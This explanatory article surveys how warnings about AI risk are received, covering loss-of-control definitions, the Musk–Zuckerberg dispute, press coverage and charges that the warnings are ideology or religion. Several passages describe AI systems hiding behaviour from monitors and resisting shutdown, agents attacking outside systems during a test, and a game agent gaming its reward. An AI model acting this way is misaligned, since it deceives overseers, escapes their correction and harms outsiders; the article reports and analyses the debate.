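# How technology leaders' warnings about AI are received: charges of ideology, personal reputation and public opinion

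## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use their minds, such as writing, programming and planning. Since 2014, some prominent technologists and scientists have warned that future AI could become more capable than humans, escape their control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Other prominent people, some of them in the same industry, have called the idea nonsense. Warnings from inside the industry revived the debate in September 2026, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Much of the debate is about what the people giving the warnings believe, what they sell, and whether they mean what they say.

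### The claim

Researchers call the event they fear "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international team of experts, defines it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. An ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, does not qualify because the chatbot's owner can still switch it off.

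Three things would have to happen together. The system would need to be able to defeat control, which means hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and continuing to run when people try to stop it. It would need a tendency to use that ability. And somebody would have to give it enough access to do damage. People new to the subject find the tendency hardest to believe, and the usual argument for it does not require malice. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, through training, so the goals may differ from the ones they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach without interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to conceal what it was doing and prevent a shutdown. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects this step because he thinks a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in.

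Experts disagree widely about how likely all this is. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Working from evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control. That judgement is now a year old, a long time in this field. By August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* remarked that some early signs made highly autonomous, goal-directed systems an imminent concern. A month later Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was writing after a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computer systems during a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He worried that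 within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei estimates that a botnet of that kind might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, from which humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Speakers on all sides switch between the two kinds of risk and then deny things their opponents have not asserted. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. That contradicts anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody by then, but it is compatible with Amodei's botnet forecast.

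### What the claim leaves out

People worry about AI for many other reasons. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which include both loss of control and everyday unreliability; and systemic risks, such as lost jobs. The 2026 edition of their report omits bias, where a system treats some groups of people unfairly, because they narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most advanced systems.

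These harms differ in who is in charge when they happen. In a loss of control, nobody is in charge any more, while in the other cases a person or company still is. A swindler who clones a voice is using AI as he intends, an employer who replaces clerks with software has got what he paid for, and a bank whose program turns down the wrong applicants can quickly withdraw it.

The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it belongs under misuse or loss of control. Veiga's example of misuse is a criminal who creates and spreads a disease that kills most of the world's population. That would be an existential risk or close to it, yet a human being would be in command throughout. The warnings often mix the categories. Amodei lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption in a single sentence. A listener who fears for her job may agree with the whole list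 without having formed any view about extinction.

The worries also compete for regulators' limited staff and money. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that if governments overestimate the risk of loss of control, they may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, though it supports continued monitoring of the abilities that would make loss of control possible. Among the general public, the worries compete for salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds. Salience is distinct from which side people take, since someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and go months without thinking about it.

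### The people

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Oddly, the heads of these companies are among those warning about AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of slowing down.

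Amodei justifies building AI despite its dangers by arguing that if careful companies abstained, either humanity would lose the benefits, which he expects to include cures for most major diseases, or authoritarian governments would control the technology. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the danger depends on how developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, rather than being a fixed probability. Both arguments rest on the assumption that his company's presence makes the outcome better, which many of his critics dispute.

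Opponents often call such people "doomers", a usually hostile label for those who think AI may cause a catastrophe, and one that few of them like. Amodei has used the label against others. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often used exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Semafor noted that the same essay also attacked people who dismiss the risks. Euronews' guide to the dispute, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), later counted Amodei himself among the doomers, opposite Huang.

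Huang is the most visible of the technology leaders and investors who dismiss the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook dismissed them in an early quarrel with Elon Musk, and the investor Marc Andreessen put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero in 2024. Huang still told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but said they were a matter for engineers and existing laws.

Scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI, put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent in 2024, all things considered. LeCun, who was then still at Meta and so hardly independent of the industry, put it below 0.01 per cent in the same year. Others side with neither camp, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry's claims for years. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026)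 describes watching clips of Altman (the head of OpenAI), Huang and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who calls AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and finding none of them credible.

Another group of critics cares most about what AI companies are already doing to workers, public debate and democracy. They tend to distrust both the industry's warnings and its promises. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls talk of coming superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) speculative hype that grew out of cult-like beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but disagrees with him about who should restrain it, and does not want the industry to regulate itself.

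Politicians came to the subject later, and their positions do not strictly follow party lines. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in introducing a bill on evaluating AI risks, including loss of control. In September 2026 leading figures in the Trump administration accused effective altruism of promoting AI "doom" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The movement tries to use evidence and numbers to work out how to do the most good, and it funds much work on AI risk. Critics quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called the attack a distraction from growing public concern.

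### Four replies to a warning

Suppose Ana Holt, the head of a fictional frontier AI company, tells a newspaper, "Within five years we may build a system that we cannot switch off, and a great many people could die." Her critics might answer in any of these ways.

1. *It is false.* "Systems like hers lose the thread on long tasks, and if one did misbehave the engineers would notice and unplug it."
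2. *It is irresponsible to say.* "She is scaring people who can do nothing about it."
3. *It is ideology.* "She belongs to a movement that was expecting this before the technology existed. She would say the same whatever the evidence was."
4. *It is self-interested.* "She wants safety rules that her smaller rivals cannot afford. Besides, 'too powerful to control' is a splendid advertisement."

Only the first reply is about AI. Engineers can at least partly test it by giving systems long tasks and checking whether the monitors catch bad behaviour. The charge of irresponsibility concerns the effects of speaking, the charge of ideology concerns where Holt's belief came from, and the charge of self-interest concerns what she gains by voicing it. Any of these charges can be correct even if her warning is also correct. Holt might profit from new rules and still be right about the switch. She might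 have joined the movement because its arguments persuaded her, in which case her membership is little evidence of whether those arguments are good. She could also be wrong even if she had no ideology and nothing to gain.

The replies depend on one another, though. Whether it is irresponsible to frighten people depends a good deal on whether the danger is real, so a critic who calls a warning irresponsible has often assumed that it is false without arguing for it.

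In real disputes, critics make several of these replies at once. Huang made three in his interview, as Hong reported it. He said that the predictions had no basis in science, that they were "irresponsible", and that, since they made no sense to him, the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added that he did not know what the motives were. Huang infers the hidden motive from the falsity of the predictions, so he offers no separate evidence of it to a listener who is not yet convinced that the predictions are false.

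A single word can also make two accusations. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump spent 14 September 2026 calling AI risk a hoax and asking why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. A hoax is a deliberate falsehood, so calling a warning a hoax accuses whoever gives it of both error and deceit. Similarly, calling a group a "cult" accuses its members of being both wrong and ideological.

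Defenders of the people who warn about AI also use a loaded term, "well-meaning", which takes a side by assuming good intentions. Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, has tried to put prudence ahead of profit, and that it has spoken up about risk even when this brought accusations of hype, doomerism or regulatory capture (rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain). Karpf grants, for the sake of argument, that the concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. A person can be sincere and still benefit commercially, and outsiders cannot directly observe the intentions of either man or the company. It is safer not to assume good or bad faith in anyone, whether they warn or dismiss the warnings, and to look at what they said, what they did and what they stood to gain.

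### Timeline

- **2014:** Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*; public warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking
- **January 2015:** open letter on research for beneficial AI
- **2017:** quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg
- **March 2023:** open letter calling for a pause in the training of advanced AI
- **May 2023:** one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI
- **November 2023:** first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England
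- **October 2025:** statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face; *Pacing the Frontier*
- **September 2026:** researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic; *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Trump's "hoax" posts; Huang's CBS interview
- **November 2026:** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*

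## What happened when Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed in public?

On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. There, on 19 November, Zuckerberg, two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives tried to change Musk's mind, but failed.

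The dinner became public only in June 2018, when *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) described it in the New York Times. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it in detail, so Metz relied on others, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun remembered Musk saying "I genuinely believe this is dangerous". LeCun disagreed with Musk and worked for Zuckerberg, so he had little reason to make Musk look sincere.

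### The Luddite award

In December 2015, before Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg became public, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, and mentioned Musk and Stephen Hawking. The Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) said the award was meant to show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" can stifle progress.

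ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of a month-long public vote. Anyone could vote online, and the nine other candidates included US states that had banned red-light cameras, so the figure is not a guide to public opinion. In the same announcement, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, took back much of the insult. He said that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. ITIF still accused them of irresponsibility, on the grounds that frightening talk would reduce funding and political support for AI research.

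ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on a computing association's blog, called the awards "dumb". It noted that the main winners for 2014 were the states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had thus defended Musk's company the year before it counted him among the Luddites.

### Three days in July 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted them to regulate it early, because he thought people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He also gave them an example much like one he had used in a documentary, which Vanian (2017) quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* for Fortune. An investor tells an AI system to maximise the value of his portfolio, and the system bets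 against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. Nobody wants the war, but the investor forgot to rule out the worst ways of reaching his goal.

On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions in a live Facebook video. A viewer who had recently watched an interview with Musk asked him about AI. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that in some ways he thought doing so was "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, but Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, called the answer "a scorching criticism" of Musk.

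Early on 25 July, a Twitter user tagged Musk in a post that linked to a local business newspaper's story and said Zuckerberg "blasts" Musk's warnings. Musk replied at 3:07 a.m. California time: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." SiliconANGLE (2017) noted that Musk did not say how it was limited. When another user asked him for a well-written blog post with strong arguments for the sceptics, he replied that a film on the subject was coming soon.

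That evening Zuckerberg posted about his optimism again and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won a prize at a top computer vision conference. Vanian took this as a hint to Musk that Zuckerberg understood more than Musk thought, and perhaps it was. But the prize is mostly evidence that Facebook had hired good researchers. It is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg understood, and it has almost no bearing on whether a machine smarter than people would be safe.

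Zuckerberg had argued in the garden that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors diagnose disease, so anyone who wanted to slow it down was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. This is a fair point about the harm delay can do. But whether delay is justified depends on how big the danger is, and Zuckerberg did not discuss that beyond agreeing that people need to be careful about what they build. He also treated AI as one thing, when a government could restrict research on superintelligence and leave driving software alone. That would have suited Musk, who was selling cars with such software.

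### How the press told it

The press covered the quarrel eagerly. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Calls Out Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘Limited Understanding’ of Artificial Intelligence* began with a "flame war alert", and Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, began with "Popcorn, please." IBTimes UK ran *Billionaire bun fight*. More sober outlets used similar language, including Agence France-Presse (AFP, 2017) in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence*, the Las Vegas Review-Journal in *Musk calls Zuckerberg’s knowledge of robots ‘limited’* and the World Economic Forum in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*. Sarah Frier, in a Bloomberg report carried by the South African site TechCentral, treated the exchange as an episode in a bad relationship, noting that a SpaceX rocket had exploded the year before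 with a Facebook satellite on board.

The table compares these seven articles and Vanian's. A reason here means something that would support Musk's or Zuckerberg's view, not just a statement that AI is risky or promising.

| Article | Words for the exchange | Reason for Musk's view | Reason for Zuckerberg's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | "duel", "jabs" | Beside a far cleverer machine, people would be like house cats; safeguards may come too late | None |
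| Las Vegas Review-Journal | "insulted", "war of words" | None | Better diagnosis, no more car wrecks |
| TechCentral (Bloomberg) | "barbs" | None | None |
| World Economic Forum | "fighting publicly" | None | Safer cars, better diagnosis, matching patients to drugs |
| TheWrap | "flame war", "brawl" | Machines may learn fast and pursue aims their makers did not intend | Safer cars, better diagnosis |
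| IBTimes UK | "bun fight", "spat" | None | Safer cars |
| Samuelson (Fortune) | "latest punch" | None | None |
| Vanian (Fortune) | "barbs" | The investor whose AI system starts a war | Advances in health care and self-driving cars |

All eight articles used the language of a personal fight, seven of them in the headline or opening lines and Vanian's at the end. Six gave a reason for at least one man's view. Five explained Zuckerberg's and three explained Musk's, including two that explained both. Musk's total rises from three to seven if it includes articles that only mentioned the idea that machines might become cleverer than people and turn on them.

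Reporters did cover the substance of the disagreement. The World Economic Forum's article opened with two billionaires fighting, then printed Zuckerberg's case at greater length than anyone else. Musk probably came off worse because his tweet that week contained no argument, so a reporter who wanted one had to look up an old speech or film. Zuckerberg had explained himself in the video that everyone was reporting on.

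Eight articles about two celebrities are a small basis for conclusions about the press. Reporters would have been keen to cover a row between these men over almost anything, and a warning from an unknown professor might have got a drier article or none. The articles show how easily a story about a warning can leave out the arguments, but none includes information on what readers thought of the quarrel, so they don't establish that anyone dismissed the warning as a result.

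### Did Musk know what he was talking about?

Musk had told Zuckerberg that Zuckerberg did not understand AI, and AI researchers said much the same of Musk. Musk's defenders assumed that he must know more than the public because he had access to the most advanced systems through Tesla and the research laboratory OpenAI. The researcher David Ha replied that he had such access too, adding "frankly I'm not impressed at all by it", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, told Wired that he and others had tried to educate Musk and "none of it has made a dent".

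Some experts responded to the substance of Musk's speech to the governors. One expert in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* thought that machines as intelligent as people were probably at least fifty years away, and that safety researchers would have worked out the safeguards by then. The expert still agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating immediately, but wanted them to regulate "the stupid AI we have today" because of its biased algorithms, its threat to privacy and its use in weapons.

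These experts had recently been wrong about how soon AI would reach a milestone, which gave people a reason to doubt their forecasts about timing. Metz recalls that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revealed in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. Even top researchers had expected that to take another decade. Two weeks before the announcement, after the match had been played, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

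Tesla's cars were an easier target for critics. The company's driving software was in use during a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes Ryan Calo, who studies robotics policy, as finding it "interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing people after that. The crash may be a reason to doubt Musk's care as a manufacturer, and it fits Calo's wider concern with the problems AI was already causing. But the jibe is a poor rebuttal of Musk's warnings, because a death involving a company's AI software is hardly evidence that people worry too much about AI.

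### "The Imperfect Messenger"

A second fatal Tesla crash had occurred by the time Metz published his account in June 2018. He put much of his material on Musk under the heading "The Imperfect Messenger". Few people who warned about AI had Musk's technical credentials, he wrote, and few if any had spent as much time and money on it. Yet a few weeks after the dinner in Palo Alto, Musk had called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Zuckerberg had argued in the garden that journalists and others should not ignore the deaths self-driving technology could prevent, and Metz thought it remarkable that Musk, of all people, had scolded journalists for doing so.

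This is less hypocritical than it seems, because a person can consistently think that driving software saves lives and that superintelligence would be dangerous. Musk's involvement in OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015, is harder to explain. Metz describes OpenAI's goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. Musk was therefore paying people to build the thing he feared, in the hope that they would build it more carefully than others. Amodei later justified Anthropic in much the same way.

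Observers interpreted Musk's donations differently. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which studies existential risks, and he gave more to OpenAI. Metz thought the spending set him apart from other people who warned about AI, while Atkinson thought it made his alarming language ironic. Fortune (2017) attributed the OpenAI donations to Musk's "prejudice" about AI. Maureen Dowd wrote in Vanity Fair, in a passage quoted by Big Think, that some people in Silicon Valley suspected he was less interested in saving the world than in "buffing his brand". Large gifts are decent evidence that a person means what he says, but they won't change the mind of someone who thinks the belief is foolish.

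Metz's article also describes the sharpest public clash of the period, which involved neither Musk nor Zuckerberg. In March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris at a private conference that Amazon and its head, Jeff Bezos, organised in Palm Springs. Harris argued that because the world was in an arms race, researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. "I would take this personally, if it actually made sense," said Harris. Then Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, walked onto the stage and attacked Harris for three minutes. He said that existing systems were too limited to justify so much worry, and that the people who sided with Musk were philosophers, social scientists and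 writers, whose view was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

Etzioni's second point, about who holds a view, would matter if it were true, because the opinion of specialists is some evidence for people who cannot judge the question themselves. But Metz gives several reasons to doubt it, and they are enough to show that "fringe" was too strong. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told him that researchers were creating very powerful systems whose impact they could not understand. DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on AI safety. At a meeting in California in January 2017, eight members of a nine-person panel said that superintelligence was possible, and Musk, the ninth, jokingly said "No". The Future of Life Institute had organised that meeting, so the panel did not represent the whole field, and people can think superintelligence possible without worrying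 about it yet.

A small OpenAI experiment is relevant to Brooks's complaint. Researchers there trained a system to collect as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. This is similar to Musk's story about the investor, but it really happened and the stakes were much lower. The experiment does not show that a cleverer system would behave like this where it mattered, or that nobody would stop it.

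Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, told Metz that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He thought the threat had not arrived, but that people should use the time they had to prepare for it. Hassabis was also building the technology, so moderation suited his interests, as optimism suited Zuckerberg's, but his advice was still good.

Meanwhile, Zuckerberg's standing had fallen. In 2017 TheWrap called him a "wunderkind", and Vanian counted LeCun's appointment and Facebook's research papers in his favour. In April 2018 he spent two days answering questions from the US Congress about data privacy and about misinformation on Facebook before the 2016 election. Facebook had been slow to understand what was happening on its site, and Metz used its troubles to argue that technology companies should think harder about unintended consequences.

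This counted against relying on Zuckerberg's assurances, because he had failed to foresee harm from a product that he controlled and understood far better than future AI. It was not evidence about superintelligence. Zuckerberg also admitted to Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions in ways "that people don't really understand", which helped the other side of the argument.

### What the two men did next

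In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, or he may have seen that nobody was stopping and decided, as he had with OpenAI, that he would rather take part.

Musk's more recent remarks are hard to reconcile. In July 2026 he advised people to "enjoy the ride" in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). In August he said his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could not follow his reason in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026). By mid-September he was supporting Amodei's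 call for a slower pace and describing the danger as "very significant", according to Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026).

Zuckerberg has changed his mind about what is coming, but he remains an optimist. His company, now called Meta, set out to build superintelligence, and in July 2025 he published a manifesto about putting it in everybody's hands. *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, noted that even then he wrote that Meta would be careful about which capabilities it released as open source, free for anyone to copy and alter. In August 2026 he predicted in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be using superintelligence within the next few years, whereas in 2017 his allies had said that even human-level AI was half a century away.

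Zuckerberg once based his case on cars, but he now argues that the main danger is a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* that he also thinks it "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once.

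Reviewers criticised both the essay and Zuckerberg himself. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, called the essay "self-serving" and showed how closely its policy proposals matched Meta's commercial interests, including faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) brought up Facebook's history with political extremism and teenage users. The essay praises decentralisation, but Yank-Jacobs pointed out that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

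Platformer questioned Zuckerberg's motives, but its better objection was that a balance of power works when the losing side survives to try again, as it does after most lawsuits. Zuckerberg did not explain how such a balance would work against an engineered pandemic. It also helps little if AI agents stop obeying their users. Zuckerberg (2026) answered this last point on X in September, writing that people would not want to use agents that failed to do what they asked, and that companies faced liability for any harm. He added that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without first calling on others to do the same.

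But customers can punish a bad product only if they notice it is bad, and a capable system might hide its behaviour from them. They also have less reason to care about damage to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was the victim of a test rather than a dissatisfied user. That leaves liability, which can make a company pay for a hacked network but would be of little use after a catastrophe.

In 2017 Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who warned about AI. In the August essay he asked why people would "rush to build that future" if they thought AI would put most workers out of a job and make human beings matter much less. The newer question is better, and Musk has needed to answer a version of it since he helped found OpenAI.

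## Who calls AI warnings an ideology, and what do they mean?

Other critics, unlike Zuckerberg, thought they understood why people warned about AI. They called the warnings ideological because they attributed them to those people's religious instincts, business habits, philosophy or funders.

These critics mostly made their case in talks, magazine essays and social media posts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously argued against existential risk from AI. The best versions of the charge therefore appear alongside jokes and insults, and finding them takes some charitable reading.

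### A religion for clever people

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to news reports about Musk and Hawking. He said that technically minded people reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific, and then recreate the old superstitions. Their version, he said, has an end of days, when machines overtake people, and an all-powerful being whom everyone should regard with "terrified awe".

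Lanier's main complaint was economic. Translation software matched phrases against a huge stock of human translations, and companies had to collect new ones every day because slang and current events keep changing, but they did not pay the translators. Lanier thought this went unnoticed because people saw the software as a mind, much as labourers on a pyramid might believe they were serving a god when they were serving an elite. He still considered many of the believers great people.

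Lanier may well be right about the translators, but paying them would not change how dangerous the software is. He made a separate argument about danger, in which he imagined that anyone could print a cheap drone that flies off and kills people. He thought it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI system sent the drones, because the drones do the killing and society has to control them either way. That is sensible advice about drones, but police can find and jail terrorists, whereas the people who warn about AI fear a system that could plan around whatever the police did. Lanier was also speaking in 2014, and said only that no algorithm was good enough "for the time being".

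Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the religious charge at greater length in a talk in Zagreb, published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could take the "inside view" and examine their arguments, which might convince you after an hour, or you could take the "outside view" and notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison.

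Cegłowski thought AI risk looked like a religion from the outside. It had a being with the attributes of God, urgency, four routes to immortality and a need for donations. Believers multiplied enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities and concluded that nothing else was worth working on. He had heard something similar under communism, when people had to put up with shortages because fixing the world came first.

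Cegłowski's jokes have a serious point about persuasion. He knew he was easy to persuade, because late-night radio programmes used to leave him expecting a UFO to abduct him. He borrowed a remedy from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that he believed every crank history he read until he read the next one, and decided not to trust his own sense of being convinced. On this view, listeners are entitled not to believe a clever argument for something very strange, even if they cannot refute it.

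That seems right, but it only justifies waiting and does not show how likely the strange thing is. Cegłowski opened his talk with an example of the difference. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. From the outside, this was a bizarre worry about the end of the world, held by very clever people in a remote compound. The physicists at Los Alamos took the inside view, did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of doom and confident reassurances.

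Cegłowski also took the inside view. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, so superior intelligence does not guarantee control. He also thought that a complex mind would have complex motives, and would sooner write poems about paper clips than turn the universe into them. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, rightly addresses these arguments in detail before turning to how people discuss the subject. The cat argument is weak, because owners usually do get their cats to the vet. The argument about motives is better, but like the view it opposes, it is a guess about minds that nobody had built.

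Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line with approval but left out "given our current technology". The omitted words matter because researchers can now observe some of the behaviour that Cegłowski could only joke about. A month after the article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although the attack does not prove that a machine could make itself all-powerful.

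Other writers used the word "cult" less carefully. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collected accusations that researchers were founding a new religion, plotting to take over the world for the financial elite, and trying, like the Luddites, to stop technology. It dismissed some of these accusations as "empty attacks on character".

### A portrait of Silicon Valley

Cegłowski compared believers in AI risk to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows on the canvas for a monster. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed the same idea in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed in December 2017. He started with Musk's example of an AI system that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang remarked that every technology start-up would love to do the same, since it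 wants to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and escape outside control, and pays little attention to the damage.

Chiang's best argument is about why technologists kept imagining a superintelligence as a ruthless monopolist. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, and it might just as well spend all its time proving theorems that no human could understand. Chiang argued that Musk and Bill Gates expected it to be ruthless because they had been ruthless themselves.

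Chiang also considered a more cynical theory, that technology companies were warning about AI to distract people from the sale of their data. He rejected it because Zuckerberg, who had much to gain from such a distraction, was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang concluded that the fears were "probably genuine", though he did not think they reflected a real threat.

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote that he was reluctant to say a patient was projecting unless he knew the patient very well, whereas Chiang had diagnosed a whole region of California. He argued that anyone can find resemblances of this kind and gave several parodies, including one in which Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists sucked up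 university money that should have gone to the arts. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong. In his account, the theory came from Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and Silicon Valley took it up later.

This rules out projection as evidence, but it doesn't answer Chiang's question about the choice of monster. Alexander told a reader that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one, and the reader pointed out that Chiang had. Other readers then answered it. They argued that a machine that cared only about theorems could still benefit from more computers, and might take apart whatever stood in the way of getting them. They added that if a superintelligence could take almost any form, there is no reason to assume that most of them would be safe to live with.

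The first of these answers is the usual argument that almost any goal is easier to reach without interference. It may be wrong, but it does not depend on how anyone does business. Chiang's comparison lends it some support. He described companies as machines that lack insight, even though the people running them are capable of it, because the market does not reward those people for using it. If an organisation can pursue a goal that few of its members would defend, it is not absurd to worry that software might do the same.

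### TESCREAL

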